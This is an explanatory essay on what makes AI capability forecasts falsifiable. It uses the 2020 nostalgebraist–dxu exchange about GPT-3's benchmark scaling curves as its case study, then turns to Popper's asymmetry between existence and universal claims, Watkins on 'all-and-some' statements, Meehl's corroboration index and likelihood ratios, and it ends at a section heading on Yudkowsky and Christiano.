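# Concrete, falsifiable predictions in AI forecasting, and why vague expectations about scaling are hard to test

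## The dispute over GPT-3's scaling curves

AI forecasting means predicting what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. Much of it concerns benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that researchers use to compare models. A forecast is falsifiable if some possible observation would refute it. "The next model will answer at least 80% of the questions on this test correctly" is falsifiable, because a score of 79% would refute it. "Models will keep improving with scale" is much harder to refute because it doesn't specify a test or a score, so someone who believes it can call almost any result unsurprising afterwards.

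A 2020 argument over the language model GPT-3 shows that vague expectations about scaling are hard to test, even for people who know the subject well. They looked at the same graphs but could not agree on whether these showed flat lines, noise or sudden jumps, or on whether anyone should have expected those patterns.

### What the GPT-3 paper measured

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Its parameters are adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them over a large amount of text to improve those probabilities. In May 2020, Brown, Mann and colleagues described eight such models, trained at OpenAI, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The smallest had 125 million parameters, and the largest, GPT-3, had 175 billion, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind.

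A language model's loss is the average error it makes in predicting the next piece of text, so lower is better. A scaling curve plots loss against model size, data or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training). Jared Kaplan and colleagues had already found that loss falls along a smooth power law. A formula like this, which lets researchers extrapolate the curve, is called a scaling law. The GPT-3 runs extended the curve by two more orders of magnitude of compute with only small deviations. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern used the formula loss = 2.57 × C^−0.048, where C is compute in petaflop/s-days (about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP each). GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of about 1.73. Ten times the compute would multiply that loss by 10^−0.048, or roughly 0.9.

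It is hard to tell from a loss of 1.73 what a model can do, so Brown and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on benchmarks. The usual way to get a good benchmark score was fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the task, typically thousands or more. They instead used few-shot prompting, in which they put some worked examples, usually between 10 and 100, in the model's input before the question and left its parameters unchanged. On SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language-understanding tasks, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task. A fine-tuned BERT-Large, a 2018 model with about 300 million parameters, scored 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0.

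At the outset, the GPT-3 team thought it plausible that learning from examples in the prompt would show "similarly strong gains with scale", because loss falls smoothly with scale and tends to track performance on tasks. They stated this expectation without giving a figure for the size of the gains.

### The exchange under nostalgebraist's post

In *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) reviewed the GPT-3 paper on the forum LessWrong almost as soon as it appeared. He worked in machine learning and had written a lot, often admiringly, about GPT-2, OpenAI's earlier 1.5-billion-parameter model. GPT-2 had shown how far size alone could take a language model, and several groups had then built larger versions of the same design. He considered GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2".

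The benchmark results did not impress him either. The SuperGLUE score rose when the prompt went from no examples to one but barely changed with more, which did not look to him like a model learning as it went. The arithmetic prompts each contained 50 solved sums, and he asked what the fiftieth could convey that the first 49 had not. He did find it remarkable that the model could use an invented word in a sentence after reading its definition, but he complained that the team had tried this only six times.

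Elsewhere in the comments, he called better benchmark scores "utterly unsurprising". He argued that it would be very strange if language prediction steadily approached perfection without a matching trend on language benchmarks.

A commenter called dxu then asked what nostalgebraist's experience would have led him to predict, in advance, about a model with 175 billion parameters. If he had no clear prediction, dxu said, the review was hindsight. The rest of the argument depended on dxu's question.

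nostalgebraist thought the question was beside the point. He had been judging whether few-shot prompting was useful, and in his own work a few days spent preparing a dataset for fine-tuning beat anything he could do without one. He answered anyway. He would have expected better language modelling, by simple extrapolation from GPT-2 through three larger models: Megatron-LM (8.3 billion parameters), T5 (11 billion) and Turing-NLG (17 billion). On benchmarks he would have expected "similar scaling". And he would have expected fine-tuning to stay ahead of prompting by a large margin on most tasks, as it did.

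dxu thought this amounted to predicting that existing trends would continue to some unknown degree. dxu also objected that nostalgebraist kept conflating how useful a result is with how much one learns from it. A method that nobody would use today may still reveal a good deal about how larger models will behave, and dxu took that to be the point of the paper.

nostalgebraist accepted that this was a crux. If the paper showed a clear trend toward much better few-shot performance, with room to grow, he would be more impressed. He did not think it showed that. (He added in passing that one good example establishes that a paper has value, while a denial has to cover every possible example.) So the two of them turned to the curves.

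### Two readings of the same curves

Brown and colleagues included an appendix with the scores of all eight models on every task. The table gives the few-shot scores, in percent, on five of the disputed tasks. In BoolQ, the model answers yes-or-no questions. In CB and RTE, it judges whether one statement follows from another, and in WSC, it identifies what a pronoun refers to.

| Parameters | BoolQ | CB | RTE | WSC | Two-digit addition |
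|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 43.1 | 42.9 | 52.3 | 58.7 | 2.0 |
| 350M | 60.6 | 58.9 | 48.4 | 60.6 | 4.1 |
| 760M | 62.0 | 53.6 | 46.9 | 54.8 | 3.5 |
| 1.3B | 64.1 | 69.6 | 50.9 | 49.0 | 4.5 |
| 2.7B | 70.3 | 67.9 | 56.3 | 62.5 | 8.9 |
| 6.7B | 70.0 | 60.7 | 49.5 | 67.3 | 11.9 |
| 13B | 70.2 | 66.1 | 60.6 | 75.0 | 55.5 |
| 175B | 77.5 | 82.1 | 72.9 | 75.0 | 100 |

nostalgebraist saw a large group of tasks on which the curve had mostly gone flat by 175 billion parameters, still short of what fine-tuning achieves. One of these was WiC, where the model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and where GPT-3 scored 49.4%, which is chance. On other tasks, BoolQ, CB and WSC among them, he found the curve too noisy to read: the returns to scale might be large, or they might be close to zero. He granted that the trend looked better on translation, on the Winogrande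 pronoun test and on a few others. Arithmetic, he said, emerged only at very large scale, and noisily even there.

dxu saw sudden change in eight tasks, including all five in the table. BoolQ was flat for several sizes and then leapt. CB was noise followed by a leap. RTE and WSC were noise up to about 2.7 billion parameters and then improved regularly, and arithmetic stayed low until 6.7 billion before it took off. If that is right, a flat curve is weak evidence of a limit. Tasks that had defeated every smaller model gave way at 175 billion, and the ones still flat might do the same further on.

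nostalgebraist's first reaction was that this seemed fair and important. Then he went back to the graphs and saw only the bouncing around that he would expect when each plotted point rests on too little data. He did not think that more discussion of how to read them would get anywhere, and there the matter more or less stopped.

dxu and nostalgebraist are each right about some of the tasks. BoolQ fits dxu's description closely, with three models scoring within 0.3 points of one another before a gain of 7.3 at the last step. Without examples in the prompt, however, the BoolQ score fell from 66.2 to 60.5 over that same step, which is the kind of result nostalgebraist had in mind. RTE loses almost 7 points in the middle of the stretch that dxu called regular improvement, and WSC gains nothing between the two largest models. Addition is the clearest case for dxu, because the score rose from 11.9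 to 55.5 to 100 on a set of 2,000 problems, which is too large a change to be sampling error. Whether the smaller jumps exceed the noise depends on how many questions each score is based on.

The spacing of the models may also make the jumps look more sudden than they are. Across the first seven models, each step up in size is roughly a factor of two or three. The last step, from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters, is a factor of more than 13, or almost four doublings. BoolQ gained 7.3 points over that step, about 2 points per doubling. Between 350 million and 13 billion parameters, it gained 9.6 points over about five doublings, which is also about 2 points per doubling. The BoolQ scores are therefore consistent with both a plateau followed by a leap and a slow climb with a pause in it.

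### Nothing written down beforehand

One would ordinarily settle such a disagreement by checking what each party had said before the results came out, but neither pointed to any earlier statement. nostalgebraist said what he would have predicted only after reading the paper, and dxu listed jumps in curves that had already been published.

Even if nostalgebraist had written "similar scaling" in April 2020, the prediction would have been only a little easier to test. GPT-3 scored 77.5 on BoolQ, but a score of 71 could also have counted as similar scaling, if a little slow, and a score of 88 as similar scaling with a better than usual result. To make the phrase checkable, nostalgebraist would have had to specify a task, a model size and a range of scores.

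dxu's position has the same weakness and perhaps a worse one. dxu offered two hypotheses about the flat curves. Either the design of the model does not suit those tasks, so that more parameters will bring little, or 175 billion parameters are too few and a large increase will come eventually. A later jump would refute the first. Nothing refutes the second, because "eventually" has no upper limit, and a curve that is still flat at a trillion parameters leaves it standing. dxu was entitled to say that nostalgebraist had no warrant for assuming the first hypothesis. But dxu also said that neither nostalgebraist nor anyone else could have predicted the shape of the benchmark curves, and if so, the lack of a forecast was hardly a failing peculiar to nostalgebraist.

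Nostalgebraist had a somewhat stronger case than dxu suggested. He was right about the direction of the result and about fine-tuning, for which the SuperGLUE averages of 71.8 and 89.0 are good evidence. (There were exceptions, such as the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, where GPT-3 beat the fine-tuned systems that also had to answer from memory.) It was also reasonable to call the loss unsurprising, since Kaplan and colleagues had published their power law before GPT-3 appeared and the new models stayed close to it. In the thread, he also predicted that the gaps on the flat tasks were unlikely to close, and he named the tasks. Another reader later reported that someone had closed half the gap on WiC just by rewriting the prompt, with no fine-tuning. What that shows is debatable, but it can be compared with nostalgebraist's prediction because he had named WiC.

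dxu, for their part, was right about the central point. "Unsurprising" is a claim about a state of mind before the event, and the only evidence for it was nostalgebraist's recollection afterwards.

### Hindsight

Recollection is poor evidence here because of hindsight bias. Once people know an outcome, they tend to judge it more predictable than it was. Even honest people remember the considerations that pointed to it better than those that pointed elsewhere.

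Nostalgebraist cited Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG among his reasons for expecting the trend to continue. Yonatan Bisk and colleagues had drawn the opposite lesson from the same two models in an earlier paper, which Brown and colleagues quote. Turing-NLG was twice the size of Megatron-LM but scored only 1.5% better on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Bisk and colleagues concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then beat the previous best LAMBADA score by 8 points with no examples in the prompt and by 18 points with examples. Bisk and colleagues had made no numerical forecast, but they had based their conclusion on a named benchmark, so the GPT-3 result clearly counted against it.

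Gwern, who thought GPT-3 enormously important, had also misjudged it. Gwern had taken Megatron-LM, T5, Turing-NLG and some other models as signs that the curves were starting to bend, and that by 100 billion parameters further scaling might be hard to justify. Other informed people took the same models as evidence that scaling would continue, so it is hard to maintain that the answer was obvious. One commenter on nostalgebraist's post was somewhere in between, having known of the earlier scaling results without quite believing them "deep down". The commenter put their confidence that language models would scale up at perhaps 60% before the paper and 90% after it. Those figures also date from after the event, but they do indicate how much the paper changed that reader's confidence.

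In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern asks whether anyone predicted quantitatively that this would happen where it did, and answers, "Not that I know of." Gwern thinks AI researchers in general have no coherent model of how progress happens and "do not learn from any falsified predictions". Experts had spent years explaining why deep learning would stall, Gwern writes, and few of them admitted the error afterwards. Gwern asks those who remained sceptical whether they had made written predictions of capabilities like GPT-3's, and what specific task and what specific number would change their minds. These questions are very similar to dxu's.

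The essay criticizes experts for not learning from their falsified predictions, but also for never making numerical predictions that anyone could falsify. These charges are in some tension, since people who make no such predictions have few falsified ones to learn from. Probably both are fair, to different people or to different statements. The second seems more serious to me, because vague forecasters never find out they were wrong. Gwern did a little better, predicting from the graphs that benchmarks like Winogrande would fall by the time models reached 10 trillion parameters. That prediction includes a benchmark and a model size, but not what score would count as falling.

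*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) gives Gwern's account of how opinion changed in the two years after GPT-3. According to Gwern, the general reaction at first was disappointment. Within about half a year, researchers were saying they had predicted the result all along, and by 2022 they found it boringly obvious that a larger model trained on more data would do better. This is one partisan's impression, and Gwern names no researcher who changed position. Still, the pattern is what hindsight bias would produce, and without dated statements nobody could show that any particular researcher had changed their story.

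### What nostalgebraist took back

nostalgebraist returned to the post in a self-review, by which time he had gone over the same ground more carefully in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). He still endorsed most of his criticisms. The team had described few-shot prompting as "meta-learning", or learning how to learn, and he thought the description had caused a lot of confusion. He also still thought that they had spent most of their effort getting a 175-billion-parameter model to do what BERT could already do, which was if anything an argument against prompting.

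Among other things, he also withdrew his complaint about the name GPT-3, which he now called inane. He had thought it obvious that nobody would use few-shot prompting in practice, and had assumed that OpenAI reported those results only to illuminate the model. Then OpenAI let outside users send prompts to GPT-3 through an API, and the release "blindsided" him. He had stated a version of his assumption in the comments, where he wrote that he expected people would always prefer fine-tuning as a tool. That was the closest he came in the exchange to a forecast that events could contradict, and to some extent they did.

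nostalgebraist made another admission that relates more directly to the word "unsurprising". He had written as though everyone agreed that scaled-up transformers (the type of network used in both GPT-2 and GPT-3) are fundamentally like smaller ones. He still believed this, but he conceded that he had been more confident than he had reason to be and that no such consensus existed. He had also called the work about the least interesting transformer paper one could imagine in 2020, which he now judged "just wrong, even as hyperbole". GPT-3 was a bigger jump in scale than earlier models, and he thought it was valuable to know the result of such a jump, even if it was nothing especially novel.

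## Existence claims and universal claims about a research result

While arguing with dxu, nostalgebraist pointed out that the two sides were not equally hard to defend. "There is value in this paper" is an existence claim, meaning that there is at least one x, where x is a respect in which the paper is valuable. "There is no value in this paper" is a universal claim, because it covers every respect in which the paper might be valuable, including those that nobody has thought of yet. nostalgebraist did not want to make the universal claim, and said only that he had "not seen any x yet".

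### Popper's asymmetry

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the standard account of this difference in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). One white raven proves the claim that there are white ravens, but no number of black ravens refutes it, since a white one may live somewhere nobody has looked. One white raven also refutes the claim that all ravens are black, which no number of black ravens can prove.

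Negating either kind of claim gives a claim of the other kind. To deny that all ravens are black is to assert that some raven isn't. An observation that refutes a universal claim therefore proves the existence claim that contradicts it. Popper calls both kinds "unilaterally decidable", meaning that observation can settle each in only one direction. He counts scientific laws as universal claims and compares them to prohibitions, whereas an existence claim on its own prohibits nothing. The law of conservation of energy, for example, amounts to the claim that there is no perpetual motion machine, so a working one would refute it.

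The asymmetry depends on the claim having no limits in space or time. Popper contrasts laws of physics with the claim that all human beings now alive are at most eight feet tall. This claim also begins with "all", but it concerns a finite group, so one could in principle prove it by measuring everybody.

An existence claim also becomes easier to test when it comes with directions for the search. Popper's example is hafnium, the element with atomic number 72. Chemists looked for it in vain until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. The bare claim that element 72 exists had given them no guidance on how to find it. Bohr's theory implied that a substance with particular properties should exist, and failure to find one would have cast doubt on the theory.

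Watkins, in *Between Analytic and Empirical*, uses mermaids to show how much a failed search tells us. If there is a mermaid in some region, you will find her with probability 1 if you search all of it, and with probability 0.1 if you search a random tenth. As the region grows relative to the area you can search, the probability falls toward zero, and for an unlimited region the claim that mermaids exist gives you no reason to expect to see one. So a failed search is evidence against an existence claim as long as you know how thorough the search was. If you start with a 50% probability that the mermaid is there, searching a tenth of the region without finding her should lower it to about 47%, while searching nine-tenths should lower it to about 9%.

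A research paper could be valuable in many ways, and no one knows what fraction of them a critic has considered, so "I have not seen any x yet" is hard to weigh as evidence. But the claim that a paper is valuable in some unspecified way isn't very informative either. nostalgebraist made this point when he granted that few-shot prompting might be "secretly useful" in a way the paper didn't convey, and replied that the same is true of any paper.

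### The three values nostalgebraist struck out

A critic in this position can only list the candidates and reject them one at a time. nostalgebraist asked whether few-shot prompting looked promising as models grew, and considered three things it might be good for.

He first considered prompting as a tool for people, and rejected it because he expected they would always prefer fine-tuning. Prompting saves the few days it takes to prepare a dataset, but finding a good prompt and a way to read off the answers also takes time. The results were usually worse, and the computing costs were vastly higher. He later withdrew this judgment, after OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to outside users. The word "always" had made it a universal claim, which a single user with good reason to prefer prompting would refute. By 2026, typing a request is the ordinary way to use a language model, although developers train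 those models much further before anyone prompts them. Prompting and fine-tuning turned out to complement each other more than they compete, which neither side of the 2020 argument had suggested.

His second candidate was that GPT-3 showed that transformers are very general reasoners. He rejected this because performance varied so widely from task to task, even though loss fell smoothly. Some weaknesses, such as common-sense physics, persisted at every size. He also counted the late and noisy emergence of arithmetic against the model, because he considered arithmetic very basic. dxu replied that arithmetic may be basic for people but is not a natural task for a network that learns by predicting text, so its appearance at all was strong evidence of generalization.

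The arithmetic results partly support both dxu and nostalgebraist. GPT-3 answered 80.2% of three-digit additions correctly. Its developers searched the training text for 2,000 of these problems and found only 17, so memorization can't explain much of the score. The wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which is a mistake in doing the calculation. But GPT-3 got only about a quarter of four-digit problems and a tenth of five-digit ones right, and a reliable general method of addition would not deteriorate like that. Later models became much better at arithmetic and at reasoning generally, so dxu was right about where the trend was heading. But nostalgebraist's doubt that the 2020 results had already demonstrated general reasoning seems reasonable.

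The last candidate was a role as a component of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. nostalgebraist saw no clear trend toward human-level few-shot performance on most tasks. He thought that if transformers played any part in AGI, it would be through more effective ways of querying them, such as fine-tuning under the control of another module. Later, in *larger language models may disappoint you*, he allowed that bigger models "might end up as sub-systems in an AGI one day". This statement is milder, and nothing could refute it, because it contains both "might" and "one day".

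This candidate has held up fairly well. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern asked whether people would soon be discussing, without much excitement, schemes that seemed ludicrous in 2020. The example was a transformer a hundred times larger, trained on text, video and images, at the core of an agent that learns and plans across thousands of tasks such as coding. A note from October 2025 reads, "Roughly, yes." This is the essay's assessment of its own speculation, but the agents of 2026 do have language models at their core. They also depend on extensive training beyond text prediction, so nostalgebraist was right that few-shot prompting alone would not be enough. People still disagree about what would count as AGI, so nobody can yet say for certain whether nostalgebraist was wrong to reject the third candidate.

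### Useful results and informative ones

dxu made two complaints about this way of judging the paper. One was that nostalgebraist had never stated his standard. He had said it was difficult to express what he found unimpressive without knowing more about the other side's position, and dxu replied that the difficulty arose because his standards of impressiveness were opaque.

A critic who rejects a candidate should say what would make him reconsider. nostalgebraist came close to doing so for the third candidate, since a clear trend toward human-level scores would have impressed him. He gave no such condition for the second, and "very generic reasoners" could mean almost anything. But anyone who claims that the paper has value should also give an example, because a critic can hardly reject a candidate that nobody has named. His opponents were slow to give one. When he asked another commenter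 what the paper's main significance was, the commenter accused him of bad faith. dxu eventually named the results' implications for few-shot prompting in still larger models.

nostalgebraist compared himself to a dog owner reading a paper that sets out to demonstrate that dogs feel empathy. The owner already believes that they do, and merely finds the experiment clumsy. Likewise, he had seen GPT-2 use words with great subtlety and did not need a benchmark to persuade him that these models understood language. This is a good explanation of why he was unimpressed. It also implies that his verdict was partly about what he had believed beforehand, and other readers had believed other things.

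dxu's other complaint was that he had confused how useful a result is with how informative it is. nostalgebraist had offered BERT as a comparison: anyone could see from the BERT paper that the method was better, and people adopted it quickly. dxu answered that the purposes differed. The BERT paper introduced a new training method and showed that it beat the old ones. The GPT-3 paper took an existing method and tested it at a size that nobody had reached before.

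The official assessments of the paper by Brown and colleagues clearly separate the two kinds of claim. The meta-review acknowledges that GPT-3 was behind the best existing systems on most tasks, and says the novelty was its strong performance across diverse tasks with few or no examples. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020) later gave the paper an award, calling the finding "a very surprising result". One of the NeurIPS reviewers wrote that the work "redefines what we thought was possible". Award citations and enthusiastic reviews tend to flatter, but hindsight bias makes results seem less surprising afterwards, so surprise reported afterwards is somewhat better evidence than a reported lack of it.

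How informative a result is depends on what the reader already believed. For the commenter who went from 60% to 90% confidence that language models would scale up, the odds rose sixfold, from 3:2 to 9:1. The same sixfold increase would take a reader who started at 98%, or 49:1, to 99.7%, a change of less than two points. Both would have responded correctly to the same evidence. The second reader could honestly call the paper unsurprising, but that would show only that this reader had little left to learn from it, not that the paper was uninformative.

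So dxu was right that there are two kinds of value here, and that ruling out practical uses does not rule out the other kind. But the complaint does not fit nostalgebraist's whole argument. Only the first of his three candidates is about usefulness in dxu's sense. The second is entirely about what the results show, and the third is mostly a prediction about larger models. He had also explained that he cited his practical experience only to judge whether the capabilities were useful, not to judge what they were.

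One can find out whether a method is useful by waiting to see whether people use it. Finding out whether a result is informative requires knowing what well-informed people expected before they saw it, which is much harder to reconstruct later.

### What a model can do

Claims about capabilities have the same logical structure. "GPT-3 can do this task" is an existence claim because it means that some combination of prompt, settings and tools gets the model to do the task. In July 2020, Gwern (2020) reminded GPT-3 users that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." (Sampling a model means having it generate text.) In the vast majority of cases where GPT-3 had seemed to fail, Gwern had eventually found a prompt and settings that worked.

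The published GPT-3 scores were lower bounds on what the model could do, since other prompts produced better results. Adding commas to large numbers greatly improved its arithmetic, because of how the model breaks text into chunks. Better wording raised its score on WiC from chance to over 70%. On French-to-English translation, a prompt with no examples beat the paper's ten-example prompt, perhaps because the model continued the ten examples as if they were a story.

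Gwern argues in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the question to ask about GPT-3 is "whether there is any way which it might work", not whether there is some way it might not. This is sensible advice for someone exploring a new system, but it is a lopsided rule for settling disputes, because a defender of the model can respond to any number of failures by proposing another prompt. The space of prompts has no known size, so nobody can tell whether a hundred failed attempts have covered most of it or almost none.

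Successes also need more scrutiny than the rule suggests. Nearly any model will give the right answer if the prompt contains it. Trying many prompts can also produce a high score by luck. If a model guesses at random on 100 yes-or-no questions, its score will average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If someone tries 20 prompts and the guesses under each are independent, the best score will average about 59%. To prove the existence claim, one would have to run the best prompt again on new questions.

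### Claims that language models cannot do something

"Language models cannot do X" is a universal claim about both models and prompts, so it is falsifiable. People who make such claims deserve some credit for that, even when they are wrong.

In 2020, for example, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. In an appendix, they had GPT-2 complete the phrase "Three plus five equals" five times. Four of the completions gave a number (seven, six, ten and five), and the other turned into a story. They concluded that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM" (language model). They ran their tests in December 2019, and by the end of May 2020 GPT-3, trained only to predict text, had its perfect score on two-digit addition.

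The fact that GPT-3's sums were in digits and Bender and Koller's was in words is only a weak defence of their claim. A better defence is that producing the right number does not prove that a model understands numbers. That may be true, but then the appendix never tested the main thesis, and a defender would have to name some other observation that could count against it. Because Bender and Koller named a specific problem and a whole class of models, readers could at least see that this part of their case had failed. Their evidence about GPT-2 was also weak, since five samples from one prompt can't establish what the model was unable to do.

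The GPT-3 team reported that none of its eight models could reverse the letters in a word. On a test of 10,000 common words, the largest model got 0.44% right with 100 examples in the prompt. This claim was better defined than Bender and Koller's because it covered eight particular models and came with a score, but it was still open-ended about prompts. Later models can reverse words, and a model that is allowed to write and run code can do it with one line. The team didn't specify whether the claim excluded tools, so it is defensible either to count the code solution as a counterexample or to reject it.

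nostalgebraist's forecast in *larger language models may disappoint you* is harder to score. He expected that larger models "won't be 'smart' in any way that GPT-3 is not". They would produce text that sounded like abstract reasoning more easily, but would remain weak at it compared with their other abilities, and "little will come of it". The last part has failed if one applies it to the language models of 2026, which have proved open conjectures in mathematics. One might object that he was writing about larger versions of GPT-3, and that later models owe much of their skill at reasoning to other kinds of training. He set no date and did not specify which later systems would count. The part about being "smart" is beyond scoring altogether, because he put the word in quotation marks and gave no test for it.

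### Claims that mix "every" and "some"

Some of the most common opinions about scaling contain both "every" and "some". An enthusiast may hold that for every task there is some scale at which a model solves it. A sceptic may hold that there is some task no model will solve at any scale. If S(t, s) means that a model of scale s solves task t, the enthusiast's claim is ∀t ∃s S(t, s) and the sceptic's is ∃t ∀s ¬S(t, s). Each claim is the negation of the other, so one must be true.

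The enthusiast claims that a large enough model can solve any given task, and the sceptic claims that some task defeats models of every scale. No finite amount of evidence can establish who is right. A task that has defeated every model tested might still be solved by a larger one, and models that have solved every task tested might still fail at another. Neither claim can be proved either, because proving one would mean refuting the other.

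| Claim | What would prove it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| This model can do task t | one prompt that works | no finite search |
| No model can do task t | no finite search | one model and one prompt |
| For every task, some scale is enough | no finite search | no finite search |
| For some task, no scale is enough | no finite search | no finite search |

Watkins calls statements like the enthusiast's "all-and-some" statements. His example is the claim that every substance is soluble in some solvent. The claim seems to gain support each time something dissolves, and when a substance doesn't dissolve, one can always say that its solvent hasn't been discovered yet. Similarly, each benchmark that a larger model solves looks like confirmation of a scaling trend, and followers of the trend can say that any unsolved benchmark just needs a bigger model.

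Naming a single task helps test the sceptic's claim more than the enthusiast's. The enthusiast's "Some larger model will solve WiC" is an existence claim, which is safe from refutation, while the sceptic's "No larger model will solve WiC" is a universal claim, which the next model could refute. Nostalgebraist and dxu were roughly in these positions in 2020, when nostalgebraist said that the gaps on certain named tasks were unlikely to close and dxu answered that they might close eventually.

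Logical form alone does not determine whether a statement can be falsified. *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?* (Mongin, 1986) challenges the usual view that such statements cannot be, using utility theory in economics as its example. A simpler example is "Every task has an answer key and some scale at which a model solves it", which has the all-and-some form but is refuted by a single task without an answer key. The enthusiast's claim is hard to refute because its "some" requires an open-ended search.

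### Putting limits on a claim

Watkins thinks such statements become testable when they yield what he calls "circumscribed" existence claims, which specify where to look. "Everybody has a soul-mate somewhere" doesn't specify this, but "Everybody has a mother to whom an umbilical cord once joined them" does, so tracing one person's life back to a test tube would refute it. He also describes a man who supposes that three years of hard research will be enough to find a cure for a disease. Three years without a cure would refute that supposition. If the man goes on believing in a cure regardless, his belief has become an article of faith. Watkins adds that such stubbornness is sometimes more fruitful in science than giving up. That is a good reason to let people pursue ideas they cannot test yet, even though their hopes are not forecasts.

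For claims about AI, the limits have to cover at least the tasks, the models, the date and the elicitation, which is the effort put into drawing out a model's capabilities. Suppose an enthusiast and a sceptic choose ten benchmarks. They consider only models that companies release before 2029 and train with no more than 10^27 FLOP. They allow 20 prompts for each model on each benchmark, with no outside tools, and count a benchmark as solved if any pairing of model and prompt scores 90% and does so again on fresh questions. The enthusiast says models will solve all ten, and the sceptic says at least one will remain unsolved.

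If 30 models qualify, there are 10 × 30 × 20 = 6,000 combinations to try, which is tedious but finite. Either the enthusiast or the sceptic could turn out to be wrong, and at the start of 2029 exactly one of them will be. The enthusiast is wrong if even one of the ten benchmarks remains unbeaten. If all ten are beaten, the sceptic is wrong and can't appeal to an eleventh task that nobody has found yet.

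The same method works for claims about a paper's value. In 2020, dxu and nostalgebraist could have replaced the question of whether few-shot prompting had any value with a short list of criteria, such as whether at least 100 businesses would be paying for a prompt-only model by the end of 2021, and whether a model ten times larger would gain 10 points on SuperGLUE without fine-tuning. To test whether the paper was informative, they could have collected forecasts from a few researchers who had not yet seen it and checked how many had guessed too low. "The paper has value" would then have meant that it met at least one of the criteria, and "the paper has no value" that it met none. Either person could have lost, nostalgebraist by overlooking a use or dxu by naming values that never materialized.

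The limits make the claim being tested narrower than the belief behind it. The enthusiast who loses in 2029 can say that the tenth benchmark had faulty questions, or that 10^28 FLOP would have been enough, and still believe that every task can be solved at some scale. The result does not refute that belief, but the enthusiast would have to propose a new limit and explain why the old one was too low. After two or three such revisions, other people could use the record of missed limits to judge how far to trust the next one.

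## How much a prediction rules out, and whether it separates rival views

Some falsifiable claims rule out much more than others. Suppose one forecaster predicts that next year's best score on a benchmark will be between 51% and 99%, and another predicts between 64% and 66%. If the score is 65%, both are right, but the narrower forecast is far more impressive. Popper treated falsifiability as a matter of degree, holding that the more a theory rules out, the more testable it is.

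### Meehl's risky predictions

In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), the psychologist Paul Meehl used the weather to show why a prediction that rules out more is more impressive when it comes true. If his theory of climate correctly predicts that it will rain at some time next April, nobody will be impressed, and nobody will care much if it correctly predicts more rain in April than in May. If it correctly predicts exactly 7 days of rain in April, people may take some notice, though they will probably put it down to luck. But if it correctly names the 7 days, they will want to hear about the theory, because there are about two million ways to choose 7 days out of 30 and a guesser would almost never get them all right.

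Meehl criticized his fellow psychologists for mostly predicting only the direction of an effect, such as which of two groups would score higher. Almost everything in psychology correlates a little with everything else, so with a large enough sample, a worthless theory has about an even chance of getting the direction right. The prediction that "scores will improve" also gives only a direction, and it is safer because the best score on record cannot fall.

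In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), Meehl proposed an index of how well a numerical result corroborates a theory:

C = (1 − D/S) × (1 − I/S)

S is the width of the range of results that were possible before the test, and I is the width of the range the theory allows. D is the distance by which the result misses the allowed range, so it is zero if the result falls inside that range. To score well, a theory has to rule out a lot and come close to the result.

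If the record on a benchmark is 50%, next year's record must lie between 50% and 100%, so S, the range of possible results, is 50 points. Someone who predicts a record of 60% to 70% allows a range of 10 points, so I is 10, and a result of 65% gives C = 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. Someone who says only that scores will improve allows nearly the whole range, so C is about zero whatever the result.

If the record reaches 85, the narrow forecast misses by 15 points, and C = 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Meehl intended near misses to get some credit, because he thought a theory that makes a very risky prediction and comes close often deserves more respect than one that makes a riskless prediction and gets it right. The index depends on the choice of S, the range of scores counted as possible. If S runs from 0 to 100, "scores will improve" gets 0.5 instead of zero, even though the forecast is no riskier. The index is therefore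 most useful for comparing forecasts of the same quantity, once everyone has agreed on S.

### Likelihood ratios

Meehl's index grades each forecast separately. The likelihood ratio compares two views directly. It is the probability that the first view gave to the result, divided by the probability that the second gave to it. The result favours whichever view gave it the higher probability. Multiplying one's earlier odds on the first view against the second by this ratio gives the odds one should hold after seeing the result.

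Suppose probability is spread evenly over scores of 50 to 100 under view A (2% per point) and over scores of 60 to 70 under view B (10% per point). A score of 65 favours B by five to one. A reader who had thought the two views equally likely should now give B about 83%. A reader who had thought A ten times as likely should still prefer A, but only by two to one. A score of 85 refutes B, because it has zero probability under B.

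Few people are so sure of a range that they would give up their whole view over a score of 71. If the holder of B spreads 5% of the probability over the rest of the range from 50 to 100, a score of 65 still favours B by 4.75 to one, while a score of 85 favours A by 16 to one. Setting aside that 5% only slightly reduces the support B gains when it is right, and it prevents outright refutation when B is wrong.

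View A is roughly the claim that "scores will improve" with probabilities attached. That claim makes improvement nearly certain, but so does almost every rival view, including the view that gains from scaling are slowing, since even a slowing trend usually adds a point or two. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to one, and an improvement provides almost no evidence for the claim over its rivals.

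A precise forecast can also fail to distinguish between two theories. Suppose the holder of view B expects steady progress indefinitely, while the holder of view C expects steady progress for a few years and then an explosion. If both forecast a score of 60 to 70 for next year, a score of 65 gives each of them 0.8 on Meehl's index, and the likelihood ratio between them is exactly one. Both deserve some credit for making a risky forecast, but the result is not evidence for one view over the other.

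### Yudkowsky and Christiano look for a disagreement

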